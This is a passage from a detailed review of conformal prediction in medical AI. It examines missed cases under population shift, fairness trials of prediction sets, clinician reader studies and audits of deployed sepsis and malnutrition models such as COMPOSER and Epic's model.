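Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured missed cases directly in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They took models trained on one group of patients to predict death from lung cancer within two years, and applied them to 123 patients from another group, 28 of whom died within two years. Patients whose label set contained only "survives" were released without review, and everyone else went to a clinician.

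In each of 200 random splits, the researchers used 31 patients to adjust the scores to the new group's death rate, 31 to calibrate the label sets and 61 to test them. The table shows the average results at 90% confidence for a model that used clinical data.

| | Coverage | Patients sent for review | Deaths among released patients, as a share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on everyone, original scores | 91.7% | 100% | 0% |
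| Calibrated on everyone, adjusted scores | 91.0% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Calibrated separately on deaths and survivors | not stated | 95.6% | 1.7% |

Adjusting the scores cut reviews by more than half and hardly changed coverage, but the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die, which the first two columns don't show. This was foreseeable from the α/p rule, because deaths were 23% of the group and a 90% guarantee allows the method to miss up to 44% of them. The model did have some ability to pick out safer patients, since about 15% of those it released died, compared with 23% overall.

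Separate calibration almost eliminated these releases, but only by sending nearly everyone to review. The method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set, but a set of 31 patients has about seven on average. In 77% of splits there were too few deaths, so every patient's prediction set had to include "dies" and the system could release no one. With 61 calibration patients, this happened in only 1% of splits. The system still sent 85% of patients to review because the model couldn't identify many as safe, and it released 6.6% of those who died.

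One way to ease such shortages is to borrow data from related diseases. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, by Papaioannou and colleagues, did this using standard hierarchies of medical diagnoses in three clinical datasets, one with more than 1,000 diagnoses. Coverage of rare diagnoses improved consistently. The method doesn't directly help when data are scarce for a group of patients, such as APOE4 homozygotes, rather than for a disease, because no medical hierarchy lists which other patients have similar prediction errors.

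### Sepsis patients at other hospitals

Small technical changes can break exchangeability, the assumption behind the guarantee. When Olsson and colleagues trained their biopsy system on slides from one scanner and tested it on images from another, its error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed at two outside laboratories. A statistical test could detect the problem with 49 slides from the new scanner, and with 10 or 12 from the outside laboratories. A hospital could therefore run such a test before relying on the system.

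A larger test of transfer comes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for choosing trial participants, unlike the sepsis alerts that hospitals already use. A drug trial needs people who will still be ill when the drug has had time to act, so the model predicts whether a patient will die within 48 hours, recover enough to stop drugs that support blood pressure, or remain ill.

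The researchers trained the model on patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 3,743 patients from other American hospitals. They set confidence at 85% for recovery and 75% for the other two outcomes. They report that conformal prediction cut errors on persistently ill patients at the outside hospitals from 53.7% to 31%. The 31% counts undecided patients in the total but not as errors. The last two columns of the table leave undecided patients out.

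| Patients at outside hospitals | Without the method: wrong / right | With the method: wrong / right / undecided | Error rate without | Error rate with, undecided left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently ill (1,283) | 689 / 594 | 398 / 294 / 591 | 54% | 58% |
| Recovered (2,151) | 455 / 1,696 | 474 / 1,279 / 398 | 21% | 27% |
| Died rapidly (309) | 198 / 111 | 58 / 76 / 175 | 64% | 43% |
| All (3,743) | 1,342 / 2,401 | 930 / 1,649 / 1,164 | 36% | 36% |

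For persistently ill patients, the method withheld 291 wrong answers and 300 right ones. Withholding 591 answers at random would have removed about 317 wrong ones. The 58% may be slightly too high, because a set that lists both wrong outcomes counts as an error even though a clinic would review it. Still, at these settings, withholding answers did not make the remaining ones more reliable for persistently ill patients. It did help for patients who died rapidly, and it worked better at the original hospital, where excluding undecided cases lowered the error rate for persistently ill patients from 41% to 34%.

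The choice of confidence levels is part of the reason. With confidence set at 80% for all three outcomes, the method classified 402 persistently ill patients correctly and 259 incorrectly, and left 622 undecided, which is better than using no method. But errors among patients who recovered rose to 696. The guarantee also weakened at the outside hospitals, where the error rates were 31% for persistently ill patients and 22% for those who recovered, above the 25% and 15% that the main settings allow. The underlying model's AUC for persistent illness also fell, from 0.81 to 0.70.

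Yang, Zhuang and colleagues argue that patients with undecided predictions are still useful to a trial. At the outside hospitals, 496 patients had prediction sets containing both "rapid death" and "persistently ill", and 71% of them were persistently ill. But the 496 excludes patients who had such a set and recovered, because the researchers count them as errors. There could be up to 474 of these patients, so the true share of persistently ill patients could be as low as 36%, barely above the 34% in the whole group.

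### Genetic scores across ancestries

In *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction*, Kodji, Attaoua and colleagues (2026) tested a model on people of different ancestries from those it was trained on, and reported the results for each ancestry. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many gene variants, and most such scores were developed in people of European descent. The team combined ten polygenic scores with sex, age at diagnosis, duration of diabetes and genetic ancestry to predict complications of type 2 diabetes. They trained and calibrated the model on 4,098 Europeans from a drug trial, then applied it to British volunteers, including 1,145 of South Asian and 749 of African or Caribbean descent.

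For each conformal result, they also took the same share of people from the top and bottom of the ordinary model's risk scores, a comparison most of these studies omit. The table shows results at the strictest error levels they evaluated, which ranged from about 4% to 12%. "Found" means the model correctly classified the person as a case.

| | All cases | Conformal: found / cases given an answer | Extreme scores: found / cases given an answer |
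|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian, stroke | 68 | 8 / 10 | 12 / 13 |
| South Asian, heart attack | 188 | 11 / 13 | 10 / 16 |
| South Asian, poor kidney function | 68 | 11 / 11 | 15 / 16 |
| African, stroke | 43 | 10 / 10 | 8 / 10 |
| African, heart attack | 50 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 11 |
| African, poor kidney function | 47 | 13 / 13 | 17 / 19 |

The conformal method missed few of the cases it classified, but it left most cases undecided. It classified only 10 of the 68 South Asian participants who had a stroke, 8 of them correctly. Across the six rows, it found 62 of 464 cases and missed 5, while the extreme scores found 71 and missed 14. With so few classified cases per row, one person can change the sensitivity by up to ten percentage points, so neither method is clearly better. Kodji and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction did not improve performance. They say its advantage is that a clinic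 can choose the tolerated error rate beforehand, and the prediction sets' error rate stayed within that limit in most settings.

The model showed no clear loss of accuracy outside the European group. When it made predictions for nearly everyone, its AUC for stroke was 0.72 in South Asian participants and 0.70 in African participants, compared with 0.62 in white British participants. Age and duration of diabetes probably account for some of its accuracy, because they predict complications in every group and don't depend on which populations geneticists have studied. The result therefore doesn't show that the polygenic scores themselves transfer well.

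### Brain recordings from new patients

Patients can differ even within one hospital's records. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, classified electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. One task was to sort short stretches of recording into six types, including several that can indicate epilepsy, and the other was to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings.

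They ran one test with all the recordings shuffled together, so the same patient could appear in both the calibration and test sets, and another only on new patients. With new patients, every method fell well short of its target coverage on the six-type task, and by a smaller amount on the other task. One method gives more weight to calibration recordings that resemble the new ones, to correct for differences between populations. It did no better than standard conformal prediction because the weights are hard to estimate when each recording has so many features.

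The researchers' best result comes from the shuffled data. Standard conformal prediction covered only 53% of recordings at a target of 80%, while a method that calibrates each recording on its nearest neighbours covered 87%. Shuffling makes the calibration and test recordings exchangeable, so standard conformal prediction should have covered about 80%, however poor the model was. The 27-point shortfall suggests a fault in the code or the data handling, which may partly explain the neighbour method's advantage. With new patients, the neighbour method produced smaller label sets, which the researchers think were too small.

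The shortfall with new patients may also have arisen partly because the researchers took the calibration set from the same pool of patients as the training data. If some patients had recordings in both, the model's errors during calibration were smaller than they would be for new patients, and the prediction sets were therefore too narrow. A clinic can avoid this by calibrating only on patients whose data were not used to build the model. It should also give each patient one score, as Tassopoulou and colleagues did with repeated brain scans, so that a thousand recordings from 20 people count as 20 calibration cases.

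## Experiments on people who use prediction sets

A prediction set helps a patient only if the doctor who reads it makes a better decision. Researchers recommended equal coverage for all patient groups years before anyone tested whether it leads to fairer decisions.

### Equal coverage across skin tones

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) made an early proposal for using prediction sets with medical images in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*. They interviewed four clinicians, two of them radiologists. One radiologist wanted simple categories such as "uncertain" and warned, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." Two of the four suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some situations. From the interviews, the researchers drew two uses for prediction sets. A set could help rule out a dangerous condition, such as bleeding in the brain before a stroke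 patient gets a clot-dissolving drug. It could also rule one in, so that an emergency department treats the sickest patients first.

Lu and colleagues trained a model to recognise 114 skin conditions in photographs and calibrated its sets separately for six skin types. At 90% confidence, separate calibration increased the average difference in set size between skin types from 3.7 conditions to 10.0 but hardly changed the average difference in coverage (2.2 percentage points before, 2.5 after). At 70% confidence, it reduced the difference in coverage from 4.8 points to 3.1 but increased the difference in set size from 8 conditions to 44. The lightest and darkest skin types got the largest sets. The researchers saw this as useful information about where the model was less certain, but they didn't test whether it helped doctors.

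### Trials with 600 volunteers

The first to test the fairness of prediction sets on people were Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and recruited 600 paid volunteers online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- In the photo task, volunteers saw a picture of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The researchers grouped the pictures by apparent age.
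- In the biography task, they read a short biography and chose from 10 occupations. The groups were women and men.
- In the voice task, they heard an actor speak and chose from eight emotions. The groups were female and male actors.

Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 volunteers to each of four arms. One arm had no help. The other three saw a model's prediction sets and their expected coverage, about 90%. One of these arms saw population-level sets, another saw group-conditional sets, and the third saw what the table calls average-size sets. Average-size sets contain every label whose probability is above a single cut-off, which is chosen to produce a certain average number of labels. Each volunteer answered 50 questions and saw the right answer after each one.

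The table shows how much each kind of set changed the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. If people are right 70% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 1.37 raises that to 76%, and one of 0.91 lowers it to 68%. The "largest gap" is the highest odds ratio in a task divided by the lowest, so 1 means every group gained equally.

| Task and group | Average-size sets | Population-level sets | Group-conditional sets |
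|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photos: middle-aged | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photos: older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photos: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| **Largest gap, photos** | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies: women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| **Largest gap, biographies** | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices: women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
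| Voices: men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| **Largest gap, voices** | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The sets helped in nearly every case, but group-conditional sets produced a larger gap between groups than population-level sets in all three tasks. For biographies, the gap also reversed, with men gaining more than women from population-level sets but less than women from group-conditional sets.

The evidence that group-conditional sets harmed anyone is weak. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photos showed older people, so each arm produced about 160 answers about them, few enough that an odds ratio of 0.91 could easily arise by chance. The largest gap also can't fall below 1, so random variation tends to inflate it, especially in the photo task, which has four groups. Cresswell and colleagues treat this gap as a descriptive figure and give no confidence interval. Their main evidence is that the same pattern appeared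 in three separate tasks.

The trials also don't show that sets are the best way to present a model's uncertainty. The comparison group had no model, so the model's best guess alone might have produced some of the gain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that researchers still lack a clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

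Suppose a model gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, and one group of patients is easier to diagnose than the other. With population-level calibration, every set contains four diagnoses and includes the correct one for 95% of patients in the easier group and 85% in the harder one. Group-conditional calibration brings both groups to 90% by cutting the easier group's sets to three diagnoses and expanding the harder group's to six.

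A reader with no knowledge of the subject who picks at random from the original sets would be right for 24% of the easier group (95% divided by four) and 21% of the harder group. With the new sets, the figures would be 30% and 15%. The new sets contain the correct answer more often for the harder group, but they are less help in finding it. Real readers know more, so the effect on them should be smaller.

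The trials showed similar changes. For photos, group-conditional calibration cut the largest difference in coverage between groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Across tasks and methods, Cresswell and colleagues found that unequal gains were associated with unequal set sizes and with differences in how often a set held a single label, but not with differences in coverage. They therefore recommend that designers aim for equal set size.

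One result in the biography task doesn't fit this explanation. The average-size sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet women gained much more from them. This gap in benefit was as large as with group-conditional sets, so something other than average set size must also matter.

### Language models in place of people

Trials with people are expensive, so Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the same three tasks to language models in *Beyond Procedure* (2026). They added a fourth task, predicting a person's income bracket from census data, and compared five ways of building prediction sets. For the tasks that people had also done, the table shows the difference in benefit between the group that gained most and the group that gained least.

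| Task | People, population-level | People, group-conditional | Language model, population-level | Language model, group-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Voices | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Across the five methods, gains tended to be more equal in all four tasks when set sizes were more equal, but less equal when coverage was more equal. In the biography data, group-conditional calibration raised coverage for men from 88% to 90%, but the share of men's sets with a single label fell from 60% to 29%. For women, that share rose from 62% to 65%.

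Liu, Yu and colleagues favour grouping labels instead of people. Their method clusters labels that are similarly hard for the model and calibrates each cluster separately, with the same cut-offs for everyone. When there are only two labels, "stable" and "progressor", calibrating each one separately is the same as the label-conditional method, which directly limits missed cases. In the tests, clustering labels gave more equal gains than population-level sets for biographies and income, but slightly less equal ones for photos and voices.

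Gains can also be equal across groups because no group gains much. On the income task, the language model was right 14.7% of the time without help, 20.4% with population-level sets and 14.9% with group-conditional sets. The gap between racial groups was slightly smaller with the group-conditional sets, but those sets barely improved accuracy.

Several results suggest that language models are not reliable substitutes for people here. The models usually followed the prediction sets more closely than people did, and in early tests the more capable models followed them even more closely. In the voice task, the model was right only 21% of the time without help, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With sets, it was right about 44% of the time, but never when it chose an emotion outside the set.

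The match between the model and people on biographies also depends on a statistical adjustment. Before the researchers adjusted for how often the model chose from the set, population-level sets looked less fair than group-conditional ones (27% against 10%), the reverse of the result in people. They took this as a reason to adjust. But the set itself partly determines how often a reader chooses from it, so the adjustment may remove some of the difference they wanted to measure.

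Even after the adjustment, the difference between 7% and 8% is too small to count as agreement. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the biography answers, one method's gap rose from 0.3% to an average of 6.5%, because random variation inflates this measure too. Language models may help researchers decide which kinds of set to test on people, but they can't show how a neurologist would respond.

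### Whether a larger set harms or protects a patient

The volunteers' tasks differed from medical practice in ways that matter for this dispute. Each question had only one right answer, whereas a patient can have two diseases. The volunteers learned the answer immediately, while a doctor may wait years to find out whether a patient with MCI develops dementia. They also couldn't order another test before answering, and the researchers counted every mistake equally.

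In a hypothetical group of 100 high-risk patients with MCI, 40 will progress to dementia. With population-level sets, 20 patients get both labels, "stable" and "progressor", and 18 progressors get only "stable". If the sets make no other errors, coverage is 82%. Group-conditional calibration raises coverage to 90% by changing the sets of 25 patients from "stable" to both labels. Of these patients, 8 will progress and 17 will not.

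The larger sets may do harm if the doctor has to guess. The original "stable" labels were right for 17 of the 25 patients (68%), so a doctor who guesses less accurately than that will make more mistakes than before. If the doctor instead orders an accurate test for everyone with two labels, the larger sets protect patients. The clinic finds 8 more progressors with 25 more tests, or about three tests per extra case.

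Some screening researchers treat uncertainty as a reason for a further check. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* interprets a prediction set containing both labels as a signal to retest the patient. In a mammography study described in RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a human reader examined every scan that had an uncertain AI score, and younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain scores.

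Equal set size also has a drawback for high-risk patients. When there are only two labels and no empty sets, equal average size means that the same share of every group gets both labels. If outcomes are harder to predict for APOE4 homozygotes, the clinic would still refer them no more often than anyone else. Their sets would also omit the true label more often, so a doctor who sees "90% coverage" on a homozygote's set would be misinformed.

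The case for equal coverage therefore seems stronger for a high-risk patient who can have a safe follow-up test. Cresswell and colleagues have the better evidence when a doctor has to choose among many diagnoses without further information. But the argument that equal coverage protects patients holds only if an uncertain result makes doctors look more carefully.

### How clinicians respond to uncertainty

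The most direct evidence is discouraging. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 physicians to diagnose and choose treatments for patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none of them.

Each physician diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see either all of the model's predictions or only some of them. For the second group, they hid predictions they already knew were mostly wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. For the diagnoses these predictions covered, accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when physicians saw the predictions and 64% when they saw the message.

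Abstention therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes physicians made. Compared with no AI, physicians who knew the model had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments but made fewer false-positive decisions, which resembles the effect of raising a threshold. Tests on stored data often assume that clinicians will read a referred case as well as they would have without the model. If Jabbour and colleagues are right, such tests overestimate how many missed cases abstention prevents.

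However, the unaided cases always came first, so the comparison with no AI isn't randomised, and practice or fatigue might explain part of the change. The physicians could still see the model's predictions for the other conditions, and a high score for heart failure might have made them less likely to also look for pneumonia. A set containing both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" might have a different effect from a message that the model defers, because the set names the disease. On the other hand, the researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the right answers. A real uncertainty method would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

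Sets did help doctors in a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists either a single suggested diagnosis or a set of them. Those who saw sets were more accurate, especially in complex cases (by 0.53 standard deviations) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (by 0.67). These are usually considered medium-sized effects. This was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which people simulate some or all of a system, so it is better evidence about the format than about how a working conformal system would perform. Its main results are also for accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms.

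Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats of AI advice in 2,020 assessments by radiologists (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Such a list resembles a prediction set but has no coverage guarantee.

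Showing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make doctors more sceptical. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model and its uncertainty scores. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines on spinal scans. When they saw its uncertainty, they rated their trust in the model at 3.8 out of 5 rather than 3.2 and spent about 39 seconds on each review rather than 45. Greater trust and faster work are improvements only if physicians still notice the model's mistakes.

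When a model scores a patient too low, showing confidence may be more dangerous than showing uncertainty, because these patients' prediction sets often contain only "stable". The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their performance overall but reduced it when the AI was highly certain.

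A search for reader studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that reports missed cases and false alarms by patient group. It is therefore unknown whether doctors correct a model's errors equally well for APOE4 carriers and other patients, or for patients of different races.

### Misreadings of the guarantee

Doctors may also misunderstand the probability attached to a set. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that when a 95% set contains diseases B and D, the disease is one of the two "with 95% probability". A doctor could easily apply that figure to an individual patient, but it is an average over patients. In the voice task that Liu, Yu and colleagues used, population-level sets with a 90% target contained the right emotion for 91% of women's recordings and 86% of men's.

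In her blog post, Jessica describes other misreadings in medical papers. The score used for calibration measures how badly a possible diagnosis fits the model's prediction, but some papers describe it as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, as if it could detect patients unlike those in the training data. A model can give a high probability to the wrong diagnosis for an unfamiliar patient and produce a reassuringly small set.

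To use newer conformal methods in a different population, the user still has to specify which kinds of difference the method should handle, such as a higher proportion of APOE4 carriers. Other papers wrongly suggest that these methods need no further assumptions. The simplest conformal method guarantees only average coverage, but critics are wrong to dismiss all conformal methods for that reason.

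Kladny and colleagues criticise the claim that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. They warn that this claim may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets that are too small, with serious consequences for patients. Clinicians could at least see that weakness if a label gave the number of calibration patients from the patient's own group, such as "90% target, based on 29 people with two copies of APOE4".

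## Observations of systems in clinical use

After a hospital installs a model, researchers can count deaths and treatments as well as prediction errors. But the model's scores influence which patients staff examine and treat, and this changes the records researchers rely on.

### A sepsis alert that can withhold its score

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert in the emergency departments of UC San Diego, uses conformal prediction to recognise unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how they built it and tested it on records from San Diego and Emory University. Every hour, it estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other data, but first it checks whether the patient resembles its training examples:

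1. A neural network condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers.
2. The system compares this list with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients about to develop sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. For each set, it calculates p, the share of stored examples that fit the set as badly as the new patient does, or worse.
4. If p is above 0.05 for at least one set, the patient gets a score. Otherwise the system labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

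Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples. If only 30 in one set and 20 in the other fit as badly as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, and COMPOSER withholds the score.

This use of conformal prediction differs from the label sets in earlier sections. It flags patients who look unusual, but a patient who looks familiar gets an ordinary score with no margin of uncertainty, even if that score is far too low.

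COMPOSER also withheld scores more often than the 0.05 would suggest. It would withhold at most about 5% of scores if new patients were exchangeable with the stored examples. In the emergency departments, it withheld 7% to 10% in the hours around the onset of sepsis and 14% to 16% at other times. In intensive care, it withheld 12% to 14% and 25% to 28%, respectively. The researchers had selected the stored examples partly for having few missing values, so ordinary patients often looked unusual by comparison.

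In Emory's emergency department records, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving less weight to old measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conformal step. Precision was nearly the same (13.4% for COMPOSER and 13.0% for the plain network). If both results counted the same alarms, COMPOSER must also have raised about three-quarters fewer correct alarms, which doesn't fit its reported sensitivity of about 70%.

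### Deaths before and after the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated before the COMPOSER model went live in two emergency departments with 1,152 treated in the five months afterwards. An alert appeared when a nurse opened a high-scoring patient's chart, and nurses answered about 55% of alerts with "will notify MD immediately".

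The researchers used earlier months to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, adjusting for season, patient numbers, age and severity of illness.

| | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
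| Received enough fluid on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

All the differences between forecast and observation were statistically significant except the one for intensive care. Mortality fell by an estimated 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths.

Most of that estimate, 1.1 points, comes from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1 point for groups of this size. A rise is plausible, because COMPOSER went live in December and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, but nobody can check its size. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

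The number of alerts also casts doubt on whether COMPOSER prevented 22 deaths. The departments received about 235 alerts a month, or 1,120 in total. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity setting, about 20% of alarms were correct. If the same share were correct here, the alerts would have identified about 225 patients with sepsis. At the forecast death rate, about 26 of them would have died without COMPOSER. Preventing 22 deaths would have required saving nearly all of those 26 patients.

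Perhaps the alerts were more accurate in use, or the patients they reached were much sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues mention another possibility, that the project made staff more attentive to sepsis in all patients.

Doctors also gave antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to an alert by saying they would notify the doctor. For one example patient, the researchers' model estimated a wait for antibiotics of 7.7 hours after this response and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But a nurse's suspicion reflects how ill the patient looks, so the alert may not have caused the difference.

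### Whether the conformal step helped

The study can't show whether withholding scores saved lives, because no patients had the same alert without the conformal step. Other changes came with the alert, including staff training and regular feedback. A commentary, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, emphasises the nurses' workflow, staff involvement and continuous monitoring.

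*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%), which is similar to the 17% estimate for COMPOSER. The conformal step may therefore have added little to what an ordinary alert would achieve, although the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

A randomised trial could isolate the effect of the conformal step by turning it on in some departments and off in others. Randomised trials of sepsis alerts are feasible. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it.

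In a later randomised trial with 66 emergency doctors, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, the San Diego group tested AI feedback on the doctors' care, not COMPOSER. UC San Diego Health disclosed in its announcement of the trial, *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026), that three of the researchers co-founded a digital-health company and hold equity in it. All three also worked on COMPOSER.

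### Patients who never got a score

In the main article on the before-and-after study, Boussina and colleagues don't report how often COMPOSER withheld a score or what happened to those patients. They list the race and sex of the patients with sepsis, but don't report deaths or missed cases by race or sex.

Across six sets of development records, COMPOSER withheld every score around the onset of sepsis for a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis. At that rate, about 13 of the 1,152 later patients would have had no score around onset. This estimate excludes people who already had sepsis when the hourly predictions began, two hours into an emergency visit.

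COMPOSER missed 4% to 10% of the patients with sepsis in those records. Most of the missed patients therefore probably received a score, but it was too low to trigger an alarm.

Earlier sections described abstention as referring a patient to a clinician. COMPOSER shows an alert only when a score is above the threshold, so a withheld score produces no alert, just as a low score does. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat patients with withheld scores differently from those with low scores. They suggest that some withheld scores could prompt further laboratory tests.

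*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that adds a check for some doubtful cases. When a patient scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, and the system then ranks the possible diagnoses. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert regardless.

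The researchers ran this system on live data without showing the results to staff. Among 754 patients, 139 of whom had sepsis, it had the same sensitivity as the original COMPOSER (70.8%) but higher precision (58.2% versus 25.1%). These figures imply that each version found about 98 cases, with roughly 70 false alarms from the new system and 290 from the original.

The evaluation rules favoured the new system, however. It can raise an alert when sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses, but the researchers counted a false alarm only when sepsis ranked first, so their count would have left out some unnecessary alerts. They also included only patients with at least one score above 0.5, which excludes anyone for whom COMPOSER withheld every score.

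### Epic's sepsis model

The sepsis model sold by Epic, a medical-records company, is much more widely used. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for the first version in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model caught 33% of cases with a precision of 12%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Epic had reported better results, but one of the researchers said the company used an imprecise definition of sepsis based on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

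COMPOSER raised fewer false alarms than this first version of Epic's model, but the size of the difference depended on the setting. In San Diego's intensive care records, COMPOSER raised 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.132 for Epic's model. In the emergency departments, the rates were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.050, although COMPOSER had the higher AUC (0.940 against 0.876).

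The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases gave precision of 13% to 26%. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

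This version has a fixed rule for missing data but no conformal step. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. As a result, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis had no usable score before they met the criteria for it. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from their sensitivity calculations. At Michigan, where 30% were excluded, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all cases.

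The researchers also compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no sign that any group was at a separate disadvantage. They report each group's AUC, median score and sepsis rate, but not the share of sepsis cases missed in each group.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently in 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, precision was 11%. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, probably because the many people who go home are easy to recognise as low risk. The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. The mix of visits may explain some of this difference, because a group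 in which more patients go home can have a higher AUC even if the model works no better for its sickest members.

Dutta and colleagues also checked how much the model adds to a doctor's own suspicion. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before that order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The main definition of sepsis in both the COMPOSER and Epic studies requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis both the model and the doctors overlooked doesn't count as a missed case. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model's sensitivity for that group will look too high.

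### A malnutrition model that scored patients too high

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit at Mount Sinai in New York, which found that the MUST-Plus model overestimated patients' risk of malnutrition. Five hospitals use the model to decide which patients a dietitian should see first. The researchers compared its scores with the dietitians' diagnoses.

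The model had an AUC of 0.81, but its scores were far too high, especially for women. According to the audit's calibration figures, women with a score of 50% had a true risk of about 18%, and men with that score had a true risk of about 29%. The difference by race was smaller, with a true risk of about 24% for white patients and 26% for Black patients at the same score.

Liou and colleagues then recalibrated the scores by fitting one intercept and slope to all patients from 2021 and 2022, and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023. The table converts their percentages into approximate patient counts.

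| | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Malnourished patients found (of 4,005) | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| False alarms | 3,450 | 930 |
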